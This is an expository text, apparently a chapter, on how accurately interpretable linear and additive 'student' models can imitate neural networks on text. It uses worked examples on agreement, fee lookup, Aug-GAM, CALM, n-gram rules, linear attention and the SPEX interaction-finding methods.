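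Let t be +1 if the first noun is plural and −1 if it is singular, and let b be the same for the second noun. Let s be +1 for "that" and −1 for "of". If the output is +1 for a plural verb, then

output = ½t + ½b − ½st + ½sb

When s is −1, the terms with b cancel and the output is t. When s is +1, the output is b. O'Donnell calls this the selection function because s selects which of the other two inputs becomes the output.

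If the three features are independent and evenly balanced, each of the four terms has a squared coefficient of ¼. Two terms are first-order, so the best linear R² is 0.5. The student gives each noun a weight of ½ and gives "of" versus "that" a weight of zero. The choice between "of" and "that" changes the answer whenever the nouns differ, but a person reading these weights would think it was irrelevant to the verb.

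Applying a cut-off to the linear model's total does not solve the problem. Changing "toys … boy" to "toy … boys" should make a plural verb less likely when "of" is between the nouns and more likely when "that" is. In a linear model, the change shifts the total by the same amount in both cases. The best possible linear student gets seven of the eight combinations right, and the one it gets wrong always has nouns that differ in number.

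Linzen and colleagues' results separate the effects of distance and interaction, although they did not test a linear student. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM to use the words before a verb to predict whether it would be singular or plural. For comparison, they trained two LSTMs that received only the nouns, in their original order. One received common nouns, and the other also received pronouns and names.

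| Test sentences | LSTM with all words: errors | LSTMs with nouns only: errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8% | 4.2% and 4.5% |
| Last noun before the verb is an attractor | 5.4% to 6.5% | 40% and 46% |
| Four attractors before the verb | 17.6% | up to 84% |

The full LSTM's accuracy barely fell as the gap between subject and verb grew to 15 words, as long as no other noun came between them. Errors became common when other nouns intervened and the network had to identify which noun was the subject.

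The noun-only networks could combine nouns in non-linear ways, yet they still failed on nearly half the sentences with an attractor, which is little better than random guessing. A linear student that sees only nouns has the same information but can't combine it non-linearly, so it is unlikely to do better. Adding features for words such as "of" and "that" would provide the missing information, but the student would still need a way to combine them with the nouns.

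Even a feature for the combination with "that" would miss some sentences, because English often leaves the word out. "The landmarks this article lists here are run-of-the-mill" means the same with "that" after "landmarks". In sentences with one attractor, the full LSTM's error rate was 9.9 per cent when the relative clause began with a word like "that" and 25 per cent when it did not. So the combination that determines the answer may involve word order and several other words.

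The LSTM had some trouble with distance, but only because it has to retain what it needs as it reads. Linzen and colleagues looked inside the network as it read "The houses that the man from the office across the street". One internal value tracked the subject in short examples but gradually lost it in this longer one, and the network predicted the wrong verb form. A linear student has every word available when it makes its prediction, but the effect of one word on that prediction can't depend on another word.

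These experiments are now mostly out of date as a measure of what networks can do. In 2016, LSTMs trained only to predict the next word did poorly on agreement. A Google language model with about a billion parameters was wrong in 28.5 per cent of sampled sentences with one attractor. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes later LSTMs that learned agreement well from next-word prediction alone, in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Better training therefore overcame much of the difficulty for networks, but it cannot do so for a linear student with fixed features, because no choice of weights computes the selection function.

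### Looking up a value

Suppose a contract lists the fees for ten services, and a question many pages later is about one of those fees. The right answer depends on both the question and a number much earlier in the text.

The student receives the ten fees as features, along with ten yes-or-no features that indicate which service the question is about. We assume that the fees are independent, with the same average and spread, and that the question is equally likely to be about any of the services. Each fee is the right answer one time in ten, so its best weight is 0.1. The question's features get no weight, because every service has the same average fee. The student therefore predicts the average of the ten fees, whatever the question is.

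For a contract with m services, the linear student's R² is 1/m, so it is 0.1 with ten services and 0.01 with 100. With two services, it is 0.5, the same as for the two nouns, because the question again selects one of two values. The R² is the same whether the fees appear twenty words or twenty pages before the question.

One extra feature solves the problem completely:

fee for the service that the question names

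A student with a weight of 1 on this feature and 0 on everything else is always right, and it is as short and easy to read as a linear model can be. But the whole task has to be done before the linear model runs, because calculating the feature means reading the question, finding the service in the contract, and copying the fee next to it.

In a closed domain, someone can write a program for this step. If the contract is a form that always lists the same ten services on the same ten lines, the program only has to read the right line. The analyst could also give the student ten product features, such as "the question names service 3" multiplied by the fee on line 3. With a weight of 1 on each, the student would be exact.

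An ordinary contract is harder. It may call the same service "maintenance" in one place and "upkeep" in another. It may say that a service costs the same as the previous one, or that it costs the standard rate, which a later section defines. The program needs further steps to handle these cases, and each new contract may require another, so the difficulty moves from fitting the weights to finding the feature.

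A teacher network that answers such questions correctly may already calculate the fee. If a weighted sum of its internal values gives the fee, the student can use that sum as its feature. But using the student then requires running the teacher on every new text, as in the flood study.

The analyst also has to confirm what the feature means. She can change the fee for the service named in the question and check that the feature changes by the same amount, then change the other nine fees and check that the feature stays the same. A feature that passes these tests on ordinary sentences may still fail on a contract that gives the fee indirectly. The label "fee for the service that the question names" would then be wrong for those contracts, although the student's formula would look the same.

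### Why the average score can still be high

The calculations so far assume independent features, but the words in real texts are strongly correlated. A linear student can therefore be much more accurate than the calculations suggest, even though it still can't handle the interaction.

If the two nouns have the same number, both singular or both plural, in 95 per cent of sentences, the best linear student still takes their average. This average is exact when the nouns match, but it is zero when they differ, which gives no information about the verb. The student's R² equals the share of sentences in which the nouns match, here 0.95, provided that singular and plural are equally common and that "of" and "that" are equally common for every combination of nouns.

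This is a shortcut, a rule that usually gives the right answer without using what makes it right. Making the verb agree with the nearest noun is another. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) points out that the nearest noun often predicts the verb form, and interprets the rise in errors with more attractors as a sign that even the LSTM relied partly on such local cues. The nearest-noun rule fails whenever that noun is an attractor, but few sentences have one.

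Linzen and colleagues' noun-only networks show that a poor method can score well on average. They were right in about 95 per cent of all sentences, and an analyst who saw only that figure might conclude that they had mostly learned agreement. Always answering "singular" would be right in 68 per cent of the same sentences without using any grammar. Only the sentences with attractors distinguish identifying the subject from guessing based on nearby nouns.

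An analyst can look for this problem by scoring the student separately on sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Linzen and colleagues recommend selecting test sentences by their grammatical complexity for a similar reason. This check works only if the analyst knows which sentences to examine.

Training on more hard sentences helps some models. When Linzen and colleagues trained their LSTM only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb, its error rate with a single attractor fell from 4.1 to 3.0 per cent. This cannot fix the linear student in the two-noun example. If the nouns differed in every training sentence, the student's best R² would be zero, because the shortcut would no longer work and the student still could not represent the rule.

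A shortcut's accuracy also depends on the kind of text. If an analyst fits the student to news reports where the nouns match 95 per cent of the time, then uses it on legal documents where they match only 70 per cent of the time, its R² falls from 0.95 to 0.70. A teacher that follows the grammatical rule would be equally accurate on both.

How well shortcuts work depends on how much a text repeats the same information. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) measures this with block sensitivity, which is based on how many separate parts of an input could each be changed, one at a time, to change the answer. The measure also takes into account how plausible each change is.

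One of their examples is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A language model suggested ten replacements for "gorgeous" that suited the rest of the phrase, and the review remained positive with all of them. The adjectives are all positive, so adding up their weights works well. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", however, has three separate places where a plausible change makes the review negative. The first review has an estimated sensitivity of 0.93 and the second 1.88.

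Sensitivity is much higher for some tasks that compare two texts, such as judging whether one implies the other. For example, does a passage about Steve Jobs leaving Apple imply that he worked there? Replacing his name in the passage changes the answer, as does replacing the company in the statement, because the answer depends on whether the names match. If there are many equally likely names and each text's name is chosen independently, knowing one name doesn't help the student predict whether the two match. The best R² for a linear student with a separate weight for each name in each text is therefore zero, as it is for parity, unless the student also has a feature for the match.

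Hahn and colleagues prove that a model cannot be highly sensitive if it averages n-gram contributions of limited size over a text. Its maximum sensitivity rises with the square of the n-gram length but does not depend on the length of the text. A longer text may contain more places where one change should reverse the answer, but the limit on the model's sensitivity stays the same.

They also estimated the sensitivity of 15 language tasks. A simple model that averages word vectors had a smaller advantage over always guessing the most common answer on more sensitive tasks, with a correlation of −0.71. For RoBERTa, a large pretrained network, the correlation was only −0.05. The sensitivity estimates relied on large networks, which could have introduced errors, but estimates based on human judgements for two of the tasks agreed closely with them.

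Among individual film reviews, too, the simple model made more errors on more sensitive sentences, while sentence length did not significantly predict errors. This fits the view that interactions, rather than length alone, cause the difficulty. But each review was a single sentence, so the result is weak evidence about documents in which the relevant words are pages apart and no n-gram can contain both.

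## How much accuracy is lost on text?

On single sentences and tweets, a readable additive student can come within about five percentage points of the accuracy of the network that supplied its features. The best-documented example is Aug-GAM (GAM stands for generalised additive model), the dictionary of phrases and weights that Singh and colleagues built with a language model. The journal version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023), renames it Aug-Linear.

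### Building the dictionary

Suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. The teacher is BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, after fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled reviews. Aug-GAM cuts each review into n-grams and passes every n-gram through BERT on its own, as if it were the whole text. BERT produces a list of numbers for each token, and averaging these gives one list of fixed length, the n-gram's embedding φ. Adding the embeddings of all the n-grams gives one list for the review. Logistic regression then fits a constant β and a single list of weights w to the labels:

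log-odds that the review is positive = β + w · Σ φ(n-gram)

Because the embeddings are simply added, each n-gram has its own coefficient, w · φ(n-gram), which a program can calculate once and store. The program can then classify a review by looking up the review's n-grams and adding their coefficients, without running BERT.

In this example with invented numbers, each embedding has two dimensions, w = (2, −1) and β = 0. If BERT gives "not" the embedding (−0.2, 0.3), "good" (1.0, 0.2) and "not good" (−0.9, 0.5), their coefficients are −0.7, 1.8 and −2.3. The text "not good" contains all three n-grams, so its total is −1.2, which gives a 23 per cent probability of being positive. Without the phrase's coefficient, the total would be 1.1, or 75 per cent. BERT processes "not" and "good" together when it embeds the phrase, so the phrase's coefficient can correct for the interaction between the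 two words.

The student trains on the true labels, not BERT's predictions, and takes only its features from BERT, as in adaptive wavelet distillation. Those features still carry what BERT learned about the task, because fine-tuning changes the embeddings.

### Five points on sentences and tweets

Singh and colleagues tested Aug-GAM on four collections of short texts. The table gives the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly.

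| Texts | Plain n-grams | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.0 | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| Average | 83.0 | 87.7 | 92.9 |

On average, Aug-GAM closed about half of the accuracy gap between plain n-grams and BERT. On the tweets it closed only a ninth, classifying about ten more tweets in every 2,000 correctly than the plain n-gram model. Singh and colleagues suggest that the tweets depend less on interactions between words. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT beat the plain n-gram model by 4.6 points there.

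A five-point gap in accuracy can also mean a large difference in the number of errors. On financial news, Aug-GAM made more than three times as many errors as BERT, with an error rate of 7.2 per cent against 2.0 per cent. Both rates may be too low, because Singh and colleagues downloaded networks that other people had fine-tuned, and the financial one may have been trained on some of the test sentences.

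Most of the benefit came from using BERT to embed several words together. When Singh and colleagues gave the student embeddings of single words only, its average accuracy was 83.0 per cent, the same as for plain n-grams. Aug-GAM became more accurate as the n-grams grew longer, while the plain models levelled off or got worse. Most long phrases are too rare for a plain model to learn their weights. About nine in ten three-word phrases appeared only once in the training data for the tweets, the financial news (91 per cent) and Rotten Tomatoes (93 per cent). In SST2 only 13 per cent did, probably because that training set contains many overlapping fragments of the same sentences. Aug-GAM has the same number of weights however many phrases there are.

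It can also assign a coefficient to a phrase it has never seen, by passing the phrase through BERT. Singh and colleagues trained a version on one- and two-word phrases from SST2, used it to calculate coefficients for three-word phrases such as "not very amusing", and compared these with people's ratings of those phrases. The rank correlation was 0.71, versus 0.49 for a plain model trained directly on three-word phrases.

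The embeddings are much less useful without fine-tuning. Accuracy on the tweets dropped from 89.5 to 67.1 per cent, far below the plain n-gram model. On financial news and SST2 it fell to roughly the plain model's level, and the student kept a clear advantage only on Rotten Tomatoes (78.1 against 75.0 per cent). An analyst who avoids training a network for the task therefore loses most of Aug-GAM's benefit. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a later relative, raised the student's accuracy by about two points on both sets of film reviews but lowered it to 77.8 per cent on financial news.

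Aug-GAM's dictionary is no smaller than that of a plain n-gram model. Deleting the phrases that appeared only once makes it about ten times smaller, but it is still too long to read in full. On two of the four datasets, a version using four-word phrases became more accurate after losing half its coefficients, though it too remained too long to read.

### Leaving the hard cases to BERT

Singh and colleagues also tried using Aug-GAM and BERT together. Aug-GAM classifies a text if it gives the most likely class a probability above a threshold, and otherwise passes the text to BERT. When Aug-GAM classified the half of the texts on which it was most confident, average accuracy was 0.53 percentage points lower than when BERT classified all of them.

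When Aug-GAM classifies all the texts, its accuracy is 5.2 points lower than BERT's, and 4.7 of those points come from the half it is less confident about. On that half it is about nine points less accurate than BERT, compared with one point on the more confident half. Its confidence is therefore a good guide to where it will do worse than BERT, at least on texts like those it trained on.

This arrangement saves computing time and gives an exact explanation for the easy half of the cases. It is less useful to someone who needs explanations, because BERT handles the hardest cases, and disputed decisions are more likely to be among them.

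On the brain recordings from the previous section, the additive student did better than BERT on average across all regions. The input was short and the recordings were noisy, and both of these conditions favour a simple model.

### Additive students of newer language models

BERT dates from 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current networks. The same is true of Aug-GAM's higher accuracy than GPT-3, a 2020 language model that averaged 64.5 per cent on the four collections with only written instructions and no training on the task.

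*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) tests an additive restriction on newer models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5. Its method, CALM, predicts deaths from hospital notes with separate sections, such as medical history and physical examination. A language model scores each section separately, and the average of these scores plus a constant determines the probability of death. The paper compares CALM with the same language models fine-tuned to process all the sections together.

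CALM can use interactions within a section but not between sections, so comparing the two versions shows roughly how much accuracy depends on combining facts from different parts of a document. Tweets can't show this. The measure is AUC-PR, which is close to the average share of actual deaths among the patients a model ranks as most at risk. A random ranking would score about 0.10 on the first two rows of the table and 0.03 on the last. Each figure in the first two rows is an average over seven models, and each figure in the last row is an average over four.

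| Notes | Sections | Reading everything together | Additive by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission notes | 8 | 0.505 | 0.473 |
| The same notes as questions and answers | 50 | 0.456 | 0.437 |
| Long discharge notes | 22 | 0.256 | 0.264 |

On the admission notes, the additive restriction, which rules out interactions between features, lowered accuracy by 0.032. Rewriting the notes as answers to 50 fixed questions lowered the unrestricted models' accuracy by 0.049, so the choice of features mattered more than the ban on interactions. The three sizes of Qwen3 lost 0.009, 0.024 and 0.036 on the notes, with the largest model losing the most. This pattern did not repeat in the question-and-answer version, which weakens the explanation that larger models use more interactions.

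The additive version lost no accuracy on the long discharge notes, the most interesting case for this topic. But only 261 of the 7,568 test patients died, so a difference of 0.008 could easily be chance. The models had also trained on just 2,534 of these notes, so they may never have learned to combine distant sections. If so, a restriction that prevents them from doing so would not reduce their accuracy.

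K and colleagues then trained the additive version of each model on both the labels and the probabilities from its teacher, the unrestricted version of the same model. For five models on the admission notes, this recovered 43 to 68 per cent of the average loss, depending on the weight given to the teacher's probabilities. There were only 7,027 training notes, so the gain fits the earlier argument that a teacher helps most when labels are few and noisy.

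CALM adds up a score for each section of text, but the scores are not linear in the words. A doctor can see that the account of the present illness raised a patient's predicted risk, but not which words mattered, because a language model with up to 8 billion parameters computes the score. The scores are still useful for finding faults. For example, one model assigned different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing.

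Ignoring word order seems to lose more accuracy when there is more training data. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) compares readable classifiers that received either the raw text or only the set of words in it. With 50 training examples, the error rate was 13.2 per cent for raw text and 13.6 per cent for word sets. With 750 examples, the rates were 6.9 and 9.0 per cent. Boosted stumps, a conventional additive model, had an error rate of 11.3 per cent. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026) claims that a readable classifier trained with a language model's help approaches the performance of transformers. That classifier learns clauses that combine several words, so it can represent interactions that a linear student can't.

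Simple models do worse when a topic has no fixed vocabulary. In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a keyword rule found 45 per cent of the news articles about uncertainty over economic policy, and the best language model found 82 per cent. Language models that read only the first 128 tokens of each article did as well as an older kind of trained classifier, the support vector machine, that read much more. *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025) also found that the better choice of model depended on the task. Llama 3 and GPT-4 could beat older methods at sorting job reviews into several categories by place of work, while simpler models offered a better balance of accuracy and speed for detecting fake news.

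None of these comparisons uses an n-gram dictionary like Aug-GAM's built from a current frontier model. According to Singh and colleagues, larger language models tend to produce better embeddings, which should help the student. But a stronger teacher is also more accurate, so the accuracy gap between them could grow or shrink.

### Predicting the next word

A sentiment classifier chooses between a few answers, and many words in a review may support the same one. A language model chooses the next token from tens of thousands, and a single earlier word can change the choice.

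Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often simple rules agree with a transformer on this task. Each rule uses at most the last seven tokens, and it can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then counts which tokens followed the matching runs in the training data. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed "the tired dog", another counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", then any token, then "dog". There are 378 such rules.

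These rules look up frequencies instead of adding weights, so they aren't linear models. But they have the same limitation as an n-gram student, because they depend on short sequences of exact words.

Nguyen compared Wikipedia articles with children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. The table shows how often a rule and the transformer rated the same token most likely.

| Rule | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
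|---|---|---|
| Always use the longest recent run found in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best choice of how many recent tokens to use | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the student in the top row is usable. For the other rows, Nguyen picked a separate rule for every prediction after seeing the transformer's output. He calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because readers can't use it to predict which rule will apply. A usable student would have to determine from the context whether "tired" matters in a given sentence, which is itself an interaction.

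Agreement was 11 to 13 points higher on the stories than on Wikipedia in every row. The stories don't have a fixed list of nameable features, but their simple language and limited subject matter make them closer to a closed domain than Wikipedia is. The difference in transformer size (160 million parameters for the stories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia) does not explain the gap. In further runs where both transformers had 1.4 billion parameters, the best rules agreed with the transformer 78.2 per cent of the time on the stories and 65.0 per cent on Wikipedia.

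Allowing longer runs also helped the fixed rule in the top row more on the stories than on Wikipedia. On the stories, its agreement rose from 48.7 per cent with three tokens to 56.7 per cent with seven. On Wikipedia, it reached 43.9 per cent with four tokens and was no higher with seven. Long runs from a new encyclopaedia article seldom occur in the training data, so allowing them makes little difference.

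These percentages measure fidelity, not accuracy. The transformer trained on the stories guessed the actual next token 69.6 per cent of the time, less often than the best rule matched the transformer. A sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways, and a writer may choose any of them.

Nguyen also found a way to predict where a simple rule would fit. He trained five copies of the transformer on the same data in different orders. Where the copies made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually matched them well, even for token sequences that were rare in the training data. An analyst who can train several copies of a teacher could use their agreement to find inputs on which a simple student is likely to match the teacher.

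The transformers trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, far more than the seven available to the rules. The remaining disagreement is 21 per cent on the stories and 32 per cent on Wikipedia. Some of it probably comes from more distant words, and some may come from combinations within the last seven tokens that no rule captures. Nguyen did not measure the two separately.

### Linear attention is not a linear model

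Researchers also distil transformers into students with "linear attention", but these are a different kind of model from the linear students discussed here, and a reader can't interpret them one coefficient at a time.

In ordinary attention, known as softmax attention, the network calculates a query for each new token and compares it with a key for every earlier token. The closer the match, the more the earlier token's value contributes to the result. The network has to store all the keys and values, so its memory grows with the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a memory S of fixed size instead. For each token, it adds the product of the key k and the value v, and it uses the query q to read the result:

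S(new) = S(old) + k vᵀ, output = S(new)ᵀ q

"Linear" refers to the running time, which grows in direct proportion to the text's length because the work per token stays constant. The output is not a linear function of the input, because the network calculates q, k and v from the text and multiplies them. If each is a weighted sum of the inputs, doubling the input values makes the output eight times larger. A complete student model also has many such layers and often billions of parameters.

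These students are still relevant because they lose distant information in a separate way. Suppose a contract has three fees and each key has two numbers. The key (1, 0) belongs to a fee of 5, (0, 1) to a fee of 9, and (0.6, 0.8) to a fee of 10. After the first two fees, the memory holds (5, 9), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. The third fee adds (6, 8), making the memory (11, 17), and the same query now returns 11. The memory has only two numbers, so it can't store three unrelated fees, whereas softmax attention would have kept all three separately.

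Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, replaced some of the softmax attention layers in transformer language models with linear attention. They trained each resulting student to match the original model, its teacher, first on its internal values and then on its output probabilities. A student with just one softmax layer did almost as well as its teacher on short commonsense questions. On RULER, a set of tests that require finding information in long texts, scores continued to rise as the student kept more softmax layers.

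The loss was larger for small models. A teacher with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.874 on RULER, and its student scored 0.541 with a quarter of the softmax layers and 0.695 with a third. A teacher with 7 billion parameters scored 0.945, and its student scored 0.858 with a quarter and 0.911 with a third. Li and colleagues point out that earlier claims of success for purely linear-attention students often relied on tests with short inputs. They trained a student in which each layer could look back only 16 tokens, and it also did well on the commonsense questions. A high score on those questions is therefore not evidence that a student can use distant words.

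Limited memory may not be the main cause. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models with 340 million parameters from scratch, without a teacher. They looked at rare two-token sequences that had already appeared in the same text, so that a model could predict the second token by remembering the earlier occurrence. When that occurrence was fewer than 512 tokens back, DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, typically gave the right token a probability 11 per cent lower than a softmax model did. When it was further back, the difference was 37 per cent. Such tokens made up only 1.7 per cent of the text, and on the rest DeltaNet was almost as good as softmax attention.

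Lindqvist and Orvieto nevertheless found that a single DeltaNet layer of the size used in these models could learn to recall 3,442 of 4,096 pairs of items when trained on that task alone. In the last fifth of the language models' training, they then emphasized recall by repeating sentences and giving more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. These changes closed the long-distance gap with a normally trained softmax model but made general prediction slightly worse. Better training can therefore recover much of the long-distance accuracy lost with linear attention, but not the accuracy lost with a linear student.

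Developers often avoid the problem by keeping some softmax layers. The students in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) keep a quarter of them, and *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) describes mixed models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters that match standard transformers on recall. These models are faster than their teachers on long texts but no easier to interpret.

### How to test distance alone

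None of these experiments varies distance while keeping everything else the same. Aug-GAM's texts are too short. CALM's hospital notes are long enough, but K and colleagues did not measure how far apart the interacting facts were. Nguyen changed how much text the rules could cover, and Li and colleagues changed the student's layers. Lindqvist and Orvieto come closest by sorting their results by distance. But a word that recurs after 600 tokens may differ in other ways from one that recurs after 20, and in their artificial recall tests the longer sequences also contained more items to remember.

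A cleaner test could use artificial texts of 1,000 words, each containing "red" or "blue" and, later, "round" or "square". The correct answer would be yes for "red" with "round" or "blue" with "square", and no for the other two pairs. If all four pairs are equally common, neither word alone predicts the answer. The experimenter would fill the rest of each text with random neutral words and vary only the distance between the two key words. The total stays at 1,000 words so that text length doesn't change with distance.

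The teacher would have to answer correctly at every distance, or its own errors would look like losses in distillation. The experimenter would also need a second task in which "red" or "blue" alone decides the answer. A linear student should do equally well on that task wherever the word appears, and if it doesn't, the neutral words are lowering its accuracy. The experimenter should vary the number of irrelevant uses of "red" and "round" separately from distance, because long natural texts contain more of them.

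If the explanation based on interactions is right, a student whose features are n-grams of up to five words should do well when "red" and "round" fit inside one n-gram, provided it has seen enough examples. Its R² should drop to about zero as soon as they no longer fit, and stay there whether the gap is ten words or 900. Adding a feature for both words appearing in the same text should restore a perfect score at every distance. A gradual decline between ten words and 900 would count against this explanation and suggest that distance itself causes some loss.

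## Can interaction terms or many local linear models close the gap?

An analyst can repair a linear student by adding terms for interactions, or by dividing the inputs into groups and fitting a separate linear model to each. For the four average house prices from earlier, in thousands, the two repairs amount to the same thing. Adding one term gives

price = 200 + 40 × town + 5 × garden + 20 × (town and garden)

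Splitting the houses by location gives 200 + 5 × garden in villages and 240 + 25 × garden in towns. This pair of models and the single model with an interaction term each use four numbers and match the teacher exactly. With more features, the two approaches differ in how many numbers they need.

### Curves and pairs

An additive student with pairwise terms is a constant plus one function for each feature and one for each chosen pair of features:

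g(x) = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can plot each single-feature function as a curve and each pairwise function as a heat map with one feature on each axis. The pairwise functions can capture some of the interactions that Tan and colleagues' additive students miss. A surrogate with few interactions can still have high average fidelity, as Liu and Yang's nearly additive surrogate of the stroke models did.

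The 13 features of the heart-disease data form 78 pairs, and 51 features form 1,275, which is too many for a reader to study a map of each. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) points to GA2M, a family of models that adds only a few two-way interactions to the curves.

Each added pair also changes the meaning of the other terms. Adding the interaction changes the garden weight from 15, the average effect of a garden, to 5, the effect in a village. A reader who wants the effect in a town has to add the interaction weight of 20. If gardens also interacted with age and floor area, no single coefficient would give the value of a garden.

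Pairwise terms can represent interactions between two features, but not among three or more. If the features are binary, independent and evenly balanced, the student's R² is the share of the variance in the Fourier terms it keeps, so the Fourier expansion shows how much adding pairwise terms helps.

| Teacher's rule | Best R², single features | Best R², all pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with the noun that "of" or "that" selects | 0.50 | 1.00 |
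| All 3 conditions hold | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| All 5 conditions hold | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| All 10 conditions hold | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| At least 2 of 3 conditions hold | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| An odd number of 3 conditions hold | 0 | 0 |

Adding pairwise terms lets the student fit the agreement rule exactly, because none of the rule's terms contains more than two features. Pairs don't help at all with "at least 2 of 3", because the linear student misses only the product of all three features.

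### Finding the few interactions in one text

A text of 1,000 words has more than 8 trillion groups of five words, but for any one text, perhaps only a few of these groups have much effect on the teacher's output. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the influential groups without trying them all.

SPEX divides one input into features, such as words or sentences. It masks some of them, replacing each with a marker that hides the original, and records the teacher's output. Each feature becomes a yes-or-no variable, either kept or masked. One of Kang and colleagues' examples is the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Using invented numbers, suppose that masking "never" and "fails" changes a network's sentiment score as follows.

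| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| Neither | 1 |

If +1 stands for kept and −1 for masked, then

score = 0.5 × never + 1.5 × never × fails

The variance is 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5, and a linear surrogate explains only 0.25 of that 2.5, so its R² is 0.1. Adding one interaction term raises R² to 1.

With n features there are 2ⁿ possible coefficients, too many to calculate. SPEX instead queries the teacher with families of masks chosen so that the results yield 256 sums of coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify the features it involves, SPEX repeats the queries with certain features reversed, masking those it had kept and keeping those it had masked. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its features are reversed, and the pattern of sign changes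 identifies the interaction.

Reversing one feature at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 features. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to repair garbled transmissions, to choose which sets of features to reverse. This cuts the number of rounds to about 50 for interactions of up to five features. SPEX uses three families of masks, so a single text takes about 3 × 256 × 50, or 38,000, queries.

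Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about written passages, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 per cent more faithful than methods that score each feature separately. Methods that list every possible interaction were about as faithful as SPEX on short inputs but soon became too slow as the inputs grew.

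In one HotpotQA case, the input had 128 sentences and the answer depended on three of them. Of the 341,376 possible three-way interactions, SPEX ranked the one among those three sentences as the most important. So a surrogate with few terms can capture a dependency between separate passages, at least in this example.

SPEX can also help diagnose a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Scores for single words attributed the error mostly to "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

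### Fewer queries, same limits

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries by using the fact that when a group of features has a large interaction, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, they removed one feature from each of the largest interactions, and more than 80 per cent of the resulting groups were also among the largest.

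Boosted trees learn interactions that build up this way well. ProxySPEX trains them on the teacher's outputs on randomly masked inputs, calculates the interaction coefficients from the trees, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity on film reviews and captioned images.

The tests covered film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. ProxySPEX was on average about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a linear surrogate with the same number of queries. As the queries increased, ProxySPEX's fidelity kept rising, while the linear surrogate's levelled off because more data cannot make up for its lack of interaction terms.

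In the comparisons on film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's queries for the same fidelity, and the whole process was three to five times faster. It still takes a lot of computation. The tests used up to 8n log₂ n queries for n features, or 7,168 for an input of 128 sentences and 36,864 for a review of 512 words. With that many queries, SPEX itself beat the linear surrogate at finding the most influential features only on the film reviews.

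ProxySPEX works less well when a large interaction has no large parts. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that boosted trees struggled with functions of this kind, the most extreme of which is parity. They also concede that interactions are harder to read than single weights. Most people wouldn't study 200 of them for one review.

More importantly, each of these surrogates describes only one input. For the contract that lists ten fees and a question about service 3, the surrogate may show that the output depends on an interaction between the service named in the question and the third line of the contract. But its variables record only whether each word of that input is present, so it cannot predict what the teacher would do if the question named service 7. That question needs a new surrogate and thousands more queries. A person who read several surrogates might guess the rule that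 connects them, but none of the surrogates contains it.

The fidelity figures also come from masked texts. A random mask hides about half of the features, so three particular sentences all remain in only about one mask in eight. A high R² over such masks shows that the surrogate predicts how the teacher responds to texts with many features missing, which may differ from how the teacher responds to complete texts.

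### One linear model per region

The other repair is to fit many local linear models, because a single model of a mixed population may be wrong for everyone in it. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, call the result a phantom population, an average case that does not exist. The garden weight of 15 is an example, because no garden in the data adds 15 to the price.

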